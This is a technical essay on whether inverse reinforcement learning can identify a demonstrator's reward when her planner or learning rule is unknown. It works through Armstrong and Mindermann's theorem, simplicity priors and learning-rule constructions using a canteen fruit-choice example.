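# Identifiability of rewards when the demonstrator's learning rule is unknown

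## What is being inferred, and what does the observer see?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what an agent wants from what it does. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward, a number attached to each action in each situation, and looks for the behaviour that earns the most of it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the inverse problem to the engineer Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether someone watching an optimal controller can recover the costs it minimises, and to economists of the 1970s who wanted to infer utility functions from people's choices.

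Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its standard form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which is to extract a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. According to the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how humans and animals learn and to supply a reward for an artificial agent to pursue. Copying the behaviour works only while circumstances stay the same, but an observer who knows the reward can also predict what the agent will do when circumstances change. For this reason, Cao and colleagues want the specific reward and not just some reward that fits the behaviour.

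Calling an agent "optimal" assumes that it has finished learning. Russell's earlier statement of the problem, in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998), did not need this assumption. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, quote him asking whether an observer can determine the reward "by observation during, rather than after, learning". The moment at which someone gives up on an option may carry information about how bad it was, and an observer who sees only a finished expert misses that information. In practice, the people whose preferences we want to infer are also often still learning. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, give the example of a film service user who tries out genres before discovering a taste for thrillers.

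### The parts of the problem

Suppose a woman starts a job where she can take a free apple or banana from the canteen each day. In her first two weeks, she takes each about equally often. By the third month, she takes a banana on four days out of five. The obvious explanation is that she prefers bananas and needed some time to find out, perhaps because the varieties were new to her. But she may prefer apples and have got into the habit of taking whatever is nearest the till.

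The demonstrator is the agent whose behaviour the observer watches to infer her reward. She is also a learner, because her behaviour is still changing. A *state* is the situation she faces, such as what is in the bowl today, and an *action* is what she does in it. The environment determines how likely each action is to lead to each next state. A *policy*, written π(a | s), gives the probability that she takes action a in state s.

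Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use the term *planner* for a function that takes the demonstrator's reward and returns her policy. The planner contains all of her rationality and all of her biases. If she is still learning, her policy also depends on her experience. A *learning rule* therefore takes a reward and the history so far, and returns the probabilities of the next action. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, split such a rule into two functions. One turns the learner's current estimates, such as how good apples and bananas are, into a policy, and the other revises those estimates after each episode. A reward and a planner or learning rule form a *compatible pair* if together they produce the observed behaviour.

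Researchers mostly describe the learner's choices in one of two ways. *Boltzmann choice* makes the probability of an action grow exponentially with its estimated value:

$$P(a \mid s) \propto \exp(\beta\, \hat{Q}(s,a))$$

Here $\hat{Q}(s,a)$ is the learner's estimate of the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s, and β measures how sharply her choices respond to differences in these estimates. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she picks the action with the highest estimate almost every time. If a banana is worth 10 to her and an apple 7, choosing the banana four times in five corresponds to a β of about 0.46. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that this formula describes only how imperfectly someone acts on her estimates, not how she learns them, so they separately assume that the estimates approach the truth.

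The other description says nothing about single choices and bounds the total loss. *Regret* is the reward forgone compared with the best fixed action:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl(R_{\text{best}} - R(a_t)\bigr)$$

Here $R_{\text{best}}$ is the reward of the best action and a_t is the action taken at step t. With several states, regret is measured against the best policy. A *no-regret learner* has average regret, Reg_T / T, that goes to zero as T grows. Each apple adds 3 units of regret for the woman in the canteen, so if she keeps choosing an apple one time in five, her average regret stays at 0.6 and she is not a no-regret learner. She can keep taking apples forever and still be one, provided their share of her choices goes to zero.

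### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

A reward is *identifiable* when the data and the stated assumptions fix it uniquely, up to harmless changes. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, formalise this by treating a source of data as a function from rewards to observations. No amount of data can distinguish two rewards that lead to the same observations. The function therefore divides all possible rewards into groups, and an observer can learn at most which group contains the true one. Learning only the group is called *partial identification*, and it can be enough. For an observer who only wants to stock the canteen, it is enough that every reward in the group ranks bananas first.

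Some of the ambiguity is a matter of units. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that adding a constant to every state's reward, or multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, leaves optimal behaviour the same in every environment. Rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) therefore represent the same preferences. The travel-choice review *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) explains when these changes are harmless. Adding a constant is harmless only if the agent cannot alter the length of the episode, because a bonus on every step of a journey makes longer journeys more attractive. Scale trades off against noise. If the woman's rewards are doubled to 20 and 14 and β is halved, her choice probabilities stay the same, so an observer can recover the scale if they already know β, but not otherwise.

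Amin and Singh put a reward that is the same everywhere in a class of its own. If nothing matters to an agent, anything she does is optimal, so an observer who assumes only optimality can never rule this out, however many experiments he runs. Their remedy is to excuse the observer from identifying a reward in that one case. (Boltzmann choice largely removes the difficulty. With β fixed, a woman who did not care about fruit would take each kind half the time.)

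*Potential-based shaping* is less obvious. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that one can take any function Φ that gives a number to each state, and replace the reward R by

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

without changing which policies are optimal. Here s′ is the state that the action leads to and γ is the discount factor, the weight on reward one step later. The proof is a cancellation. Add up the extra terms along any course of events, discounting as you go, and each state's Φ enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only −Φ of the starting state survives (in an endless process this needs Φ to be bounded). Every policy's total from that state shifts by the same amount, so their ranking stays put. Boltzmann choice does not change either, because within a state all the action values move together.

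Suppose the walk from her desk to the canteen is worth 0, a banana 10 and an apple 7. If Φ is 4 at the canteen and 0 everywhere else, and we ignore discounting, the walk becomes worth 4, the banana 6 and the apple 3. The second woman enjoys the walk and cares less about fruit, but a trip for a banana is still worth 10 and a trip for an apple 7. The formula also subtracts 4 when she walks back empty-handed, so she gains nothing by pacing up and down the corridor. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that single steps around a loop may give a positive bonus, but no policy can raise its total by looping.

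Cao and colleagues work out how much freedom this leaves. They assume an agent who maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping her choices random, which yields a form of Boltzmann choice, and an observer who knows her policy π exactly. Then for any function v on states whatsoever, the reward

$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} \mathcal{T}(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

reproduces that policy, where λ is the weight on randomness and 𝒯 gives the transition probabilities. The function v turns out to be the agent's own valuation of each state, and her policy gives no direct information about it. Counting confirms the size of the gap. With n states and k actions a reward consists of nk numbers; the probabilities in each state must sum to one, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1), and n numbers stay free. The trouble, as they explain it, is that behaviour mixes the immediate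 reward with the agent's valuation of where the action will take her. An exactly optimal agent reveals less still, since she shows which action is best in each state and nothing about the margin.

Observing the agent in more environments can help here. Amin and Singh draw a grid of squares with walls, in which an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may be that only x is rewarding, or that a square y on the way is also rewarding, but less so. Both explanations predict the same paths until the experimenter moves the walls. In one of the new layouts, x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, and the agent goes to y. Amin and Singh call this kind of ambiguity *experimental*, in contrast to the *representational* kind that comes from rescaling the reward or adding a constant to it. If the experimenter could set the transitions at will, the number of experiments needed would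 grow only with the logarithm of the number of states. For the agents that Cao and colleagues study, two environments are typically enough to determine the reward up to a constant, and in some cases two discount factors in the same environment are enough.

These results depend on which variables the reward is a function of. Amin and Singh define the reward over states, while Cao and colleagues define it over states and actions. If the reward can also depend on the next state, as in the shaping formula above, then Ng and colleagues' theorem holds in every environment with the same discount factor, so switching between such environments does not help reveal the shaping.

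Armstrong and Mindermann add a different ambiguity, which arises when the observer does not know how rational the demonstrator is. The canteen record fits a woman who likes bananas and mostly takes what she likes, but it fits equally well a woman who likes apples and mostly takes what she likes less. The two would still make the same choices if the bowl were moved or pears were added, because the second woman's planner, the rule that turns her reward into choices, cancels out her opposite reward. Observing her in more environments therefore need not help. Armstrong and Mindermann's no-free-lunch theorem shows that any reward is compatible with the behaviour under some planner. When the demonstrator is still learning, the unknown planner becomes an unknown learning rule, which can vary even more.

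### What the observer has to go on

In most formal versions of the problem, the observer sees only states and actions, in order. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' version, the observer sees the sequence (s₁, a₁, …, s_t, a_t) from a single episode, in which all of the learning takes place. Guo and colleagues study a bandit problem, a repeated choice among options with unknown average payoffs, and their observer sees only which option the demonstrator chose in each round. In both cases the demonstrator also sees the rewards she receives, and they influence her later choices, just as the taste of yesterday's banana influences what the woman in the canteen chooses today.

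The missing rewards matter more when they are random. In Giles and Chan's simulations, the reward depends only on the state and action, so each hypothesis about it also implies which rewards she received. If bananas are worth 10, she received 10 for Tuesday's banana. The observer can run the learning rule forward under each hypothesis and compare the predictions with what she did. Guo and colleagues' payoffs are random draws, so even an observer who guessed every average correctly would not know how much she received for Tuesday's banana.

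The observer may instead see only a single run of behaviour. For an agent with a fixed policy, Cao and colleagues recover the policy by counting the share of visits to a state on which she took a given action. This share converges to the true probability as long as she keeps returning to that state, so seeing enough behaviour is as good as seeing the policy. The same count misleads for a learner, because her policy changes. If the woman's rate of taking bananas rises from 50% to 80%, the average over the whole period might be 65%, which is too high for her first weeks and too low for her last.

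One way to handle a changing policy is to cut the record into short stretches and treat the policy as constant within each. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) does this for a learner whose policy changes only slightly from one episode to the next. Its error bound shows that pooling more episodes reduces the error from having few samples but increases the error from treating different policies as one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) makes the observer's job much easier by assuming access to the sequence of the learner's policies or, failing that, a batch of trajectories from each policy, already sorted. An observer can get such batches from a simulated robot by freezing it between updates and letting it act many times, but can't do the same with a human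 learner such as the woman in the canteen in her second week.

Even a perfect estimate of her choice probabilities on every day of the run would not fully describe her behaviour. A learner follows a *history-dependent policy*, which gives the probability of her next action after each possible past. Over 60 working days, two kinds of fruit allow 2⁶⁰ sequences of choices, about a billion billion, and more if we count how each piece tasted. The observer sees only one of them. What she would have done after a run of bad bananas is part of her learning rule, but the record does not show it if the bananas happened to be good. Armstrong and Mindermann set all of these difficulties aside by assuming an observer who knows the environment and the demonstrator's entire policy perfectly, and this observer still cannot tell what she wants.

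## Why can behaviour alone not separate a reward from a way of planning?

Suppose the woman in the canteen has been in her job for years and has nothing left to learn about fruit. She always takes a banana when the bananas are ripe and an apple when they are green. An observer who knows this can predict all her choices and would learn nothing more by watching her, but he still does not know whether she is getting what she wants.

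Armstrong and Mindermann study this observer. In their setup, a policy π gives one action for each state, and a reward R gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1. (A state may include everything that has happened so far, so the setup is less restrictive than it looks.) The observer looks for a compatible pair, here a planner p and a reward R for which p(R) = π. According to their Theorem 1, he can start from any reward he likes:

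$$\text{for every } \pi \text{ and every } R \text{ there is a planner } p \text{ such that } p(R) = \pi$$

A short proof uses the planner that returns π for every reward, which Armstrong and Mindermann call the *indifferent planner* and write p_π. Since p_π returns π whatever the reward R is, her behaviour rules out no reward. It also rules out few planners, because any planner that can produce π from some reward remains possible.

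Nobody thinks of a colleague as an indifferent planner, so it is tempting to shrug this off. But the observer then relies on a belief about planners that her behaviour did not give him. To work out how probable her policy is under a given reward, he has to average over planners:

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_p P(\pi \mid R, p)\, P(p)$$

He cannot evaluate the formula until he supplies P(p). Suppose he considers only two rewards, one under which the woman likes what she takes and the same reward with its sign reversed, and only two planners, one that gets her what she likes most and one that gets her what she likes least. He thinks the rewards equally likely and gives the sensible planner a probability of 99%. Two of the four combinations fit her behaviour, and he ends up 99% confident that she likes what she takes. He is probably right, but he started with that 99%, and watching her in the canteen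 for another thousand days would not change it. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's argument that, without extra assumptions, what is the case never implies what ought to be.

### Three pairs that fit any policy

Some compatible pairs, which Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate, can be built for any policy. The *greedy planner*, p_g, which is used to build them, picks the action with the highest immediate reward in the current state. The reward R_π gives 1 to the action the policy picks and 0 to every other action. In the canteen, R_π gives 1 for a banana and 0 for an apple when the bananas are ripe, and the reverse when they are green. A minus sign in front of a planner means that the planner flips the sign of the reward before planning, so −p_g picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

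| Pair | Bananas ripe | Bananas green | What she would be like |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p_π, 0) | banana, whatever the reward | apple, whatever the reward | She wants nothing |
| (p_g, R_π) | banana 1, apple 0; the higher is the banana | banana 0, apple 1; the higher is the apple | She wants exactly what she does |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | banana −1, apple 0; the lower is the banana | banana 0, apple −1; the lower is the apple | She always does what she wants least |

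All three reproduce her policy. In the first two she never makes a mistake, and in the third she makes one every day, losing one unit of reward each time. None of them describes the ordinary case, in which she mostly gets what she wants and sometimes makes a mistake.

A reversed reward can also belong to a believable person. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens, and she decides to call his bet. She may want the money and have worked out that the tens are unlikely, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his confident manner that he has them. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, but she calls either way. Reading the algorithm in Alice's head might show which reward she has, if one step estimated her chances from the cards alone. The observer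 would still have to know that this step really was such an estimate, which is hard to establish with computer code and harder with a brain.

### Does it help to prefer simple explanations?

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that favouring simple explanations does not let an observer separate a planner from its reward. This preference usually does help when many explanations fit the same data. For example, someone who has seen the sun rise every morning can invent endless rules that fit the past and fail tomorrow, but those rules take longer to write down than the rule that it rises every day.

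They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. K_L(p, R) is the length of the shortest program in the language L that outputs the planner p and the reward R. Switching languages changes this length by at most a constant, but the constant can be enormous, and someone could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the true pair.

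To exclude rigged languages, they list six operations that a sensible language should express briefly:

- run a planner on a reward to get a policy
- build the indifferent planner p_π from a policy
- build the reward R_π from a policy
- attach the zero reward to a planner
- attach the greedy planner to a reward
- flip the signs of both members of a pair

Each of these looks simple. The greedy planner, for example, needs only a loop over the actions that keeps track of the best one so far. Combined, the operations turn any compatible pair into any of the degenerate ones. A language is *c-reasonable* if no such conversion, and no flip of both signs, lengthens the description of any pair by more than c bits. It is called reasonable if c is intuitively small.

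The proof is now short. Take the shortest compatible pair, whatever it may be. Run its planner on its reward to get π, build R_π from π, and attach the greedy planner. This gives

$$K_L(p_g, R_\pi) \le \min_{p(R)=\pi} K_L(p,R) + c$$

and the same reasoning covers the other two degenerate pairs. If the shortest pair took ten million bits and c were 300, all three would fit into 10,000,300 bits. An observer who looks for short explanations will therefore find them near the front of the queue.

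The planner −p reverses the sign of its input and then applies p, so applying −p to −R gives p(R), which is π. The sign-reversed pair (−p, −R) is therefore compatible whenever (p, R) is. Reversing both signs again restores the original pair, so neither pair can be more than c bits longer than the other. For example, a program for a woman who hates bananas and always defeats her own wishes is about as long as one for a woman who likes bananas and acts on her wishes.

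A pair within c bits of the shortest may still be much less probable. A common way to turn lengths into probabilities halves the probability for every extra bit, so a pair that is 20 bits longer is about a million times less likely. One referee for NeurIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, objected that the constant in the submitted draft could be large and asked for an upper bound. The published version leaves the size of c to intuition. Still, a lead of 20 bits is a poor guide to what someone wants, because it depends on the language used to describe the pairs. An engineer who thinks in costs, as Kalman did, might prefer a language whose basic operation is to pick the lowest number, and the reversed pair could be shorter in that language. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) argues more broadly that nobody has given a serious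 foundation for believing that simpler hypotheses are likelier to be true.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. If we count running time as well as length, the indifferent planner still does well, because it is as fast as the policy itself. The greedy planner is slower, because it has to run the policy once for each available action, but it can match that speed if it can read the reward's source code and take a shortcut whenever it recognises R_π. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann answer that a degenerate pair can still meet this requirement by using the indifferent planner in some states and the greedy one in the rest. Rohin Shah, introducing Armstrong's informal version of the argument, finds it suggestive for the methods machine learning uses to penalise complicated models,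 but notes that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity.

### What remains a conjecture

Nothing so far shows that the true pair is longer than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann believe it is. Their Conjecture 9 states that a pair people would endorse as a fair account of someone's wishes and failings is not close to the minimum length. They offer no proof because they think formally defining a fair account would probably already solve the whole problem.

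"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" argues that a reasonable pair of planner and reward is more complex than the degenerate pairs, mainly because it contains more detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable account of these people has to treat this effect as a bias and specify its size, including why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs contain no such detail. Many of these details also depend on who is judging. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and people disagree about which choices in a standard gambling puzzle are rational, sometimes changing their minds when they hear an argument. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour and have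 not found one.

Some readers object that this shows only that the true pair is complex, and that it could still be the shortest way to produce the policy. A few lines of code can print a million digits of the square root of 2. The code contains a formula that the digits do not display, yet it is far shorter than the digits. Similarly, a person's actual wishes and biases might give the shortest description of her behaviour.

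The later versions of the argument do not quite close this gap. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* restates the argument as the claim that preferences and biases together contain more information than behaviour does. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, write this as H(R, p) > H(π), where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The inequality holds whenever several pairs could produce the same policy, since someone who learns the policy remains unsure of the pair. But entropy measures an observer's uncertainty over all the possibilities, while the conjecture is about the length of one particular program. Deriving the conjecture from the inequality requires the premise that no short program turns a policy into a map of its biases. The NeurIPS referee at first called a version of this premise strong and unjustified,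 but later found the explanation for it convincing and raised the paper's score.

The objectors add that the argument would also apply to physics. One can describe the history of the universe by laws and an initial state, or by a blank initial state and a single "law" that lists everything that happens. The second description is degenerate in much the same way, yet few physicists conclude that simplicity is useless to them. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* replies that the observer has a different purpose. He wants to know someone's preferences in order to satisfy them, which does not require predicting her any better. A physicist who could predict the outcome of every possible experiment would have little left to find out, whereas the observer in the canteen can already predict everything she will do and still does not know what she prefers.

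If Conjecture 9 is false, the true pair is among the shortest, along with the degenerate pairs and its own reverse. If the conjecture is true, an observer who keeps only the shortest pairs discards the true one.

### What a wrong guess can cost

Suppose the canteen manager decides to stock only one kind of fruit each day, and wants to please the woman. The fruit she likes is worth 1 to her and the other is worth −1, but he does not know whether she likes apples or bananas. If he stocks bananas and she likes apples, she loses 2 units a day compared with the best he could have done. If he tosses a coin every morning to choose, she loses 1 unit a day on average, whichever she likes. He cannot guarantee a smaller average loss.

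Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, prove the general result, and Armstrong and Mindermann take it over. Write h for the helper's policy and V_R(h) for the total reward it earns under R. The regret of h under R is max V_R − V_R(h). Under the reversed reward −R, the best policy is the one that was worst under R, so the regret of h is V_R(h) − min V_R. Add the two and V_R(h) cancels:

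$$\mathrm{Reg}(h, R) + \mathrm{Reg}(h, -R) = \max V_R - \min V_R$$

The right-hand side is the most that anyone could lose under R, so at least one of the two regrets must be half of it or more. Choosing the R with the widest gap between best and worst shows that, whatever the helper does, its regret under some reward is at least half of the largest possible.

Everitt and colleagues studied a different problem, in which a robot sees a reward signal that may be wrong. Their robot receives high reward for standing in the shower. Staying there is a mistake if the signal is corrupt and the shower is worthless, but leaving to bake cakes is a mistake if the signal is correct. In their proof, a true reward and its reverse, each with a suitable corruption, produce the same signal, so the robot acts the same in both cases. In the canteen example, the unknown planner plays the role of the corruption.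 The NeurIPS referee thought the two settings were so close that the result for unknown planners should be played down.

The bound is on the worst-case loss and does not estimate the likely loss. A manager who is 99% sure that the woman likes bananas expects her to lose only 0.02 units a day if he stocks them. That estimate depends on his confidence in her good sense, which, by the theorem, he cannot derive from her behaviour.

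Mistakes less extreme than a reversed reward can be costly too. Gorman and Armstrong simulate a system that picks one of 1,000 videos a day for a user. Five numbers describe what the user enjoys, and five more describe which tricks, such as cliffhangers, work on them. The chance that the user watches to the end is

$$e^{-\Delta_R^2 - \Delta_p^2}$$

where Δ_R is the distance between the video and the user's tastes, and Δ_p the distance between its tricks and the user's weaknesses. The two enter the formula in the same way, so without labels no viewing record could show which five numbers are the tastes. Only the tastes count towards the user's reward, however. A system that knows all ten numbers and goes for completed views gets about 77% of its videos watched to the end, and leaves users with an average reward of −2.4, worse than doing something else. Choosing by taste alone gets 46% watched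 and an average reward of about +3. These figures depend on the reward formula that Gorman and Armstrong chose, but the conflict between the two aims does not depend on the exact numbers.

### How people manage it anyway

People often agree about one another's preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that, because their theorem applies to people as well as machines, people who agree must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and about what counts as roughly rational. Gorman and Armstrong give the example that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Such assumptions seem so trivial that a programmer may build them into a system without noticing, while correcting what look like obvious errors.

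*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives a good explanation of how we extend our knowledge of someone's values to new cases. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is confident that the cousin does not want a scorpion in the bedroom. The cousin presumably values staying healthy, a scorpion threatens that, and people tend to want what serves their other aims. This reasoning assumes that people pursue their aims sensibly, but the theorem leaves open whether they do.

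Weaker assumptions rule out fewer pairs of planner and reward. Suppose the observer assumes only that the woman in the canteen does better, by her own reward, than if she chose at random. This excludes the pair in which she always does what she wants least, and it excludes the zero reward, under which no choice is better than another. It does not exclude the greedy planner with R_π, under which she wants whatever she does by habit.

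Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, considers how many assumptions an algorithm would need to tell preferences from biases. In the optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples of each are enough for it to grasp the distinction, and it can then learn the rest from psychology papers and novels. In the pessimistic scenario, the categories overlap too much. For instance, the effect of irrelevant numbers on what people will pay is formally very close to a taste. The algorithm also cannot look up the answer, because without some idea of what a preference is, it can only treat a psychology paper as more human behaviour to predict. Sammy Martin, commenting on the post, proposes comparing what people do with what they approve of, since some biases affect only one of the two. This would provide evidence that actions alone do not, but the observer would still have to assume that the differences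 come from bias.

Even complete knowledge of how someone decides may not be enough to infer their preferences from their behaviour. *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms* (2020) studies the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the split. The observer knows the simulated players' decision process, but the players' preferences can remain ambiguous.

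In practice, researchers mostly assume some form of rationality. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) infers people's goals from their movements by assuming they take a nearly shortest path. It acknowledges that strongly irrational routes would break the link between intention and behaviour. Other researchers try to learn from data how people fall short of the best choice. Abdel Sadek and colleagues list several such attempts and point out that they all assume the person's policy stays the same over time.

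## Does watching behaviour change over time remove the ambiguity?

Suppose the woman in the canteen is new in her job again, and she is still choosing bananas more and more often. The observer can now see how she responds to her own experience, which he couldn't see in a colleague with settled habits. He might hope to learn from this what she likes.

Guo and colleagues share this hope and argue that even a single demonstration can reduce the ambiguity if the demonstrator explores first and improves later.

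An example from Giles and Chan shows the appeal of watching someone learn. A demonstrator chooses between two actions. One usually leads to an apple and the other to a banana, but with probability ε she gets the other fruit instead. At ε = 0.5 her choice has no effect on which fruit she gets, so if she knows this, she picks at random and reveals nothing about her taste. But suppose she is still learning and prefers bananas. If her first choice brings a banana, she becomes more likely to repeat it, and if it brings an apple, she becomes more likely to try the other action. Her second choice is therefore evidence of her taste, even though it doesn't affect which fruit she gets.

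But the observer is relying on an assumption about her learning rule, that enjoying a fruit makes her more likely to choose it again. If she were easily bored and enjoyment made her more likely to try something else, the same second choice would point to the opposite taste. The timing of a change also depends on the rule. Guo and colleagues describe a learner who picks at random for a number of rounds fixed in advance, then always chooses whichever option did best. Over 1,000 days, she might pick at random for 100 and then take bananas for the other 900. The change in her behaviour is easy to see, but it happens on day 101 whether bananas are slightly better or much better.

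Giles and Chan's observer starts with a model of how the demonstrator learns. Guo and colleagues also assume the observer knows the demonstrator's algorithm, which they find reasonable in settings such as experiment design, where people use standard published algorithms. An observer watching the woman in the canteen has no published algorithm to rely on.

### The theorem covers learners

Armstrong and Mindermann prove their theorem for an agent with a fixed policy, but it also covers a learner because, as they point out in a footnote, a state may include the whole history. On day 61, the woman's state is then the contents of the bowl together with everything that happened on the previous 60 days, so she never meets the same state twice. Her policy stays fixed because it lists what she would do after each possible past, which includes how she would learn.

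Write h for a history of states and actions, π(a | h) for the probability that she takes action a next, and L(R, h) for the probabilities that a learning rule L gives when the reward is R. The version of the theorem for learners is then

$$\text{for every } \pi \text{ and every } R \text{ there is an } L \text{ such that } L(R,h) = \pi(\cdot \mid h) \text{ for all } h$$

To prove this, let L return π(· | h) for every history h, whatever reward it is given. L then produces the same behaviour under R as under every other reward.

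Armstrong and Mindermann do not write this version out, and nobody else appears to have published it, so it is best read as a corollary of their theorem. The closest published statement is in Armstrong's informal version of the argument, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, which defines both the policy and the reward on whole histories but does not discuss learning rules. Giles and Chan's definition of a learner is also broad enough to include the rule in the proof. They remark that it "technically allows for arbitrary changes in policies" and then restrict themselves to "reasonable" learning algorithms, which excludes that rule.

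The corollary holds even if the observer knows what the demonstrator would do after every possible history, including histories that never occurred. Collecting more records of her behaviour therefore cannot remove the ambiguity.

### A learner who reacts only to the rewards she receives

A fair objection is that the rule in the proof is hardly a learning rule, since it describes a woman who chooses bananas more often over time whatever she wants. Real learners try a banana and adjust their later choices according to whether they enjoyed it.

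*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) defines a person's strategy as a function that takes her past choices and the rewards she received for them, and returns the probabilities of her next choice. If her learning rule has to work from the rewards she received, perhaps an observer can infer those rewards from her choices.

Unfortunately, the ambiguity can remain. Suppose a banana-lover gets a reward of 10 from a banana and 7 from an apple. She starts with an estimate of 0 for each fruit. Whenever she eats a piece, she moves her estimate for that fruit one-fiftieth of the way towards the reward she received. She chooses between the fruits by the Boltzmann formula with β = 0.46. In her first two weeks she chooses each fruit roughly equally often, and after 60 days she chooses bananas about four days in five.

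Now take an apple-lover, for whom an apple is worth 10 and a banana 7. She follows the same rule, except that before updating she adds 3 to whatever a banana gave her and subtracts 3 from whatever an apple gave her. Suppose they both happen to take a banana, an apple and two more bananas:

| Day | Fruit | Banana-lover receives | Apple-lover receives | Both count it as | Chance of a banana the next day |
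|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | banana | 10 | 7 | 10 | 52% |
| 2 | apple | 7 | 10 | 7 | 51% |
| 3 | banana | 10 | 7 | 10 | 53% |
| 4 | banana | 10 | 7 | 10 | 55% |

Their estimates match each other every day, so their choice probabilities do too. Perhaps the apple-lover grew up being told that bananas are the better fruit, and corrects her own enjoyment to match. Once her estimates have settled, she loses 2.4 units a day compared with always taking an apple, but her choices don't reveal this loss.

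The same construction works for any two rewards R and R′. Let G be the rule of a learner whose reward is R. It takes the states, actions and received rewards so far and gives the probability of each next action. Define a new rule G′ by

$$G'(a \mid s_1, a_1, r'_1, \ldots, s_t) = G(a \mid s_1, a_1, r_1, \ldots, s_t), \qquad r_i = r'_i + R(s_i,a_i) - R'(s_i,a_i)$$

If the learner's reward is R′, then each r′ᵢ equals R′(sᵢ, aᵢ), and the correction in G′ turns it into R(sᵢ, aᵢ), the reward that R would have given for the same state and action. Her first choice has the same probabilities as the original learner's, the environment responds in the same way, and the same holds at every later step. She therefore behaves under R′ exactly as the original learner behaved under R.

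The learner with the new rule still reacts to what she receives. If one banana is unusually good, the apple-lover raises her estimate for bananas, just as the banana-lover would. The observer therefore cannot remove the ambiguity just by assuming that the learner responds to her rewards, or even that a better banana always makes her keener on bananas.

The correction can also be reversed, which turns any rule that fits the observed behaviour under R′ into one that fits it under R. The rules that fit the behaviour under one reward therefore correspond one-to-one with those that fit it under the other, however much the behaviour has changed.

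Random rewards do not spoil this. If the reward for a banana merely varies around an average, adding 3 turns variation around 7 into the same variation around 10. Other kinds of randomness need a random correction. Suppose every piece of fruit is simply good or bad. The banana-lover finds 80% of bananas and 50% of apples good, and the apple-lover the reverse. The apple-lover makes two corrections:

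- She counts all good bananas as good, and a random 60% of the bad ones too. A banana then counts as good with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8.
- She counts all bad apples as bad, and only a random 62.5% of the good ones as good. An apple then counts as good with probability 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5.

If the quality of each piece is independent of the others, the rewards the apple-lover counts have the same distribution as the rewards the banana-lover receives, so both women are equally likely to make any given sequence of choices. For more complicated distributions, the apple-lover could ignore what she tasted and draw an imaginary reward from the banana-lover's distribution instead, and an observer who sees only the choices could not tell the two women apart.

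### What a change in behaviour rules out

Watching behaviour change rules out some explanations. One degenerate pair for a settled agent combined the greedy planner, which always picks the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does. Suppose a person takes fruit from a bowl, and the reward depends only on what is in the bowl and what she takes. If she takes an apple on Monday and a banana from an identical bowl on Tuesday, this pair fails, because the greedy planner makes the same choice in the same state unless two actions tie for the highest reward. If apples and bananas tie, the reward does not explain why she switched.

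If we allow random choices, one switch proves little. But suppose she takes 15 bananas in her first 30 days and 24 in her last 30. If her probability of choosing a banana were constant, a difference that large would occur only a few times in a hundred. This is good evidence that she is not a Boltzmann chooser with a fixed reward and a fixed β who has always known what each fruit is worth to her.

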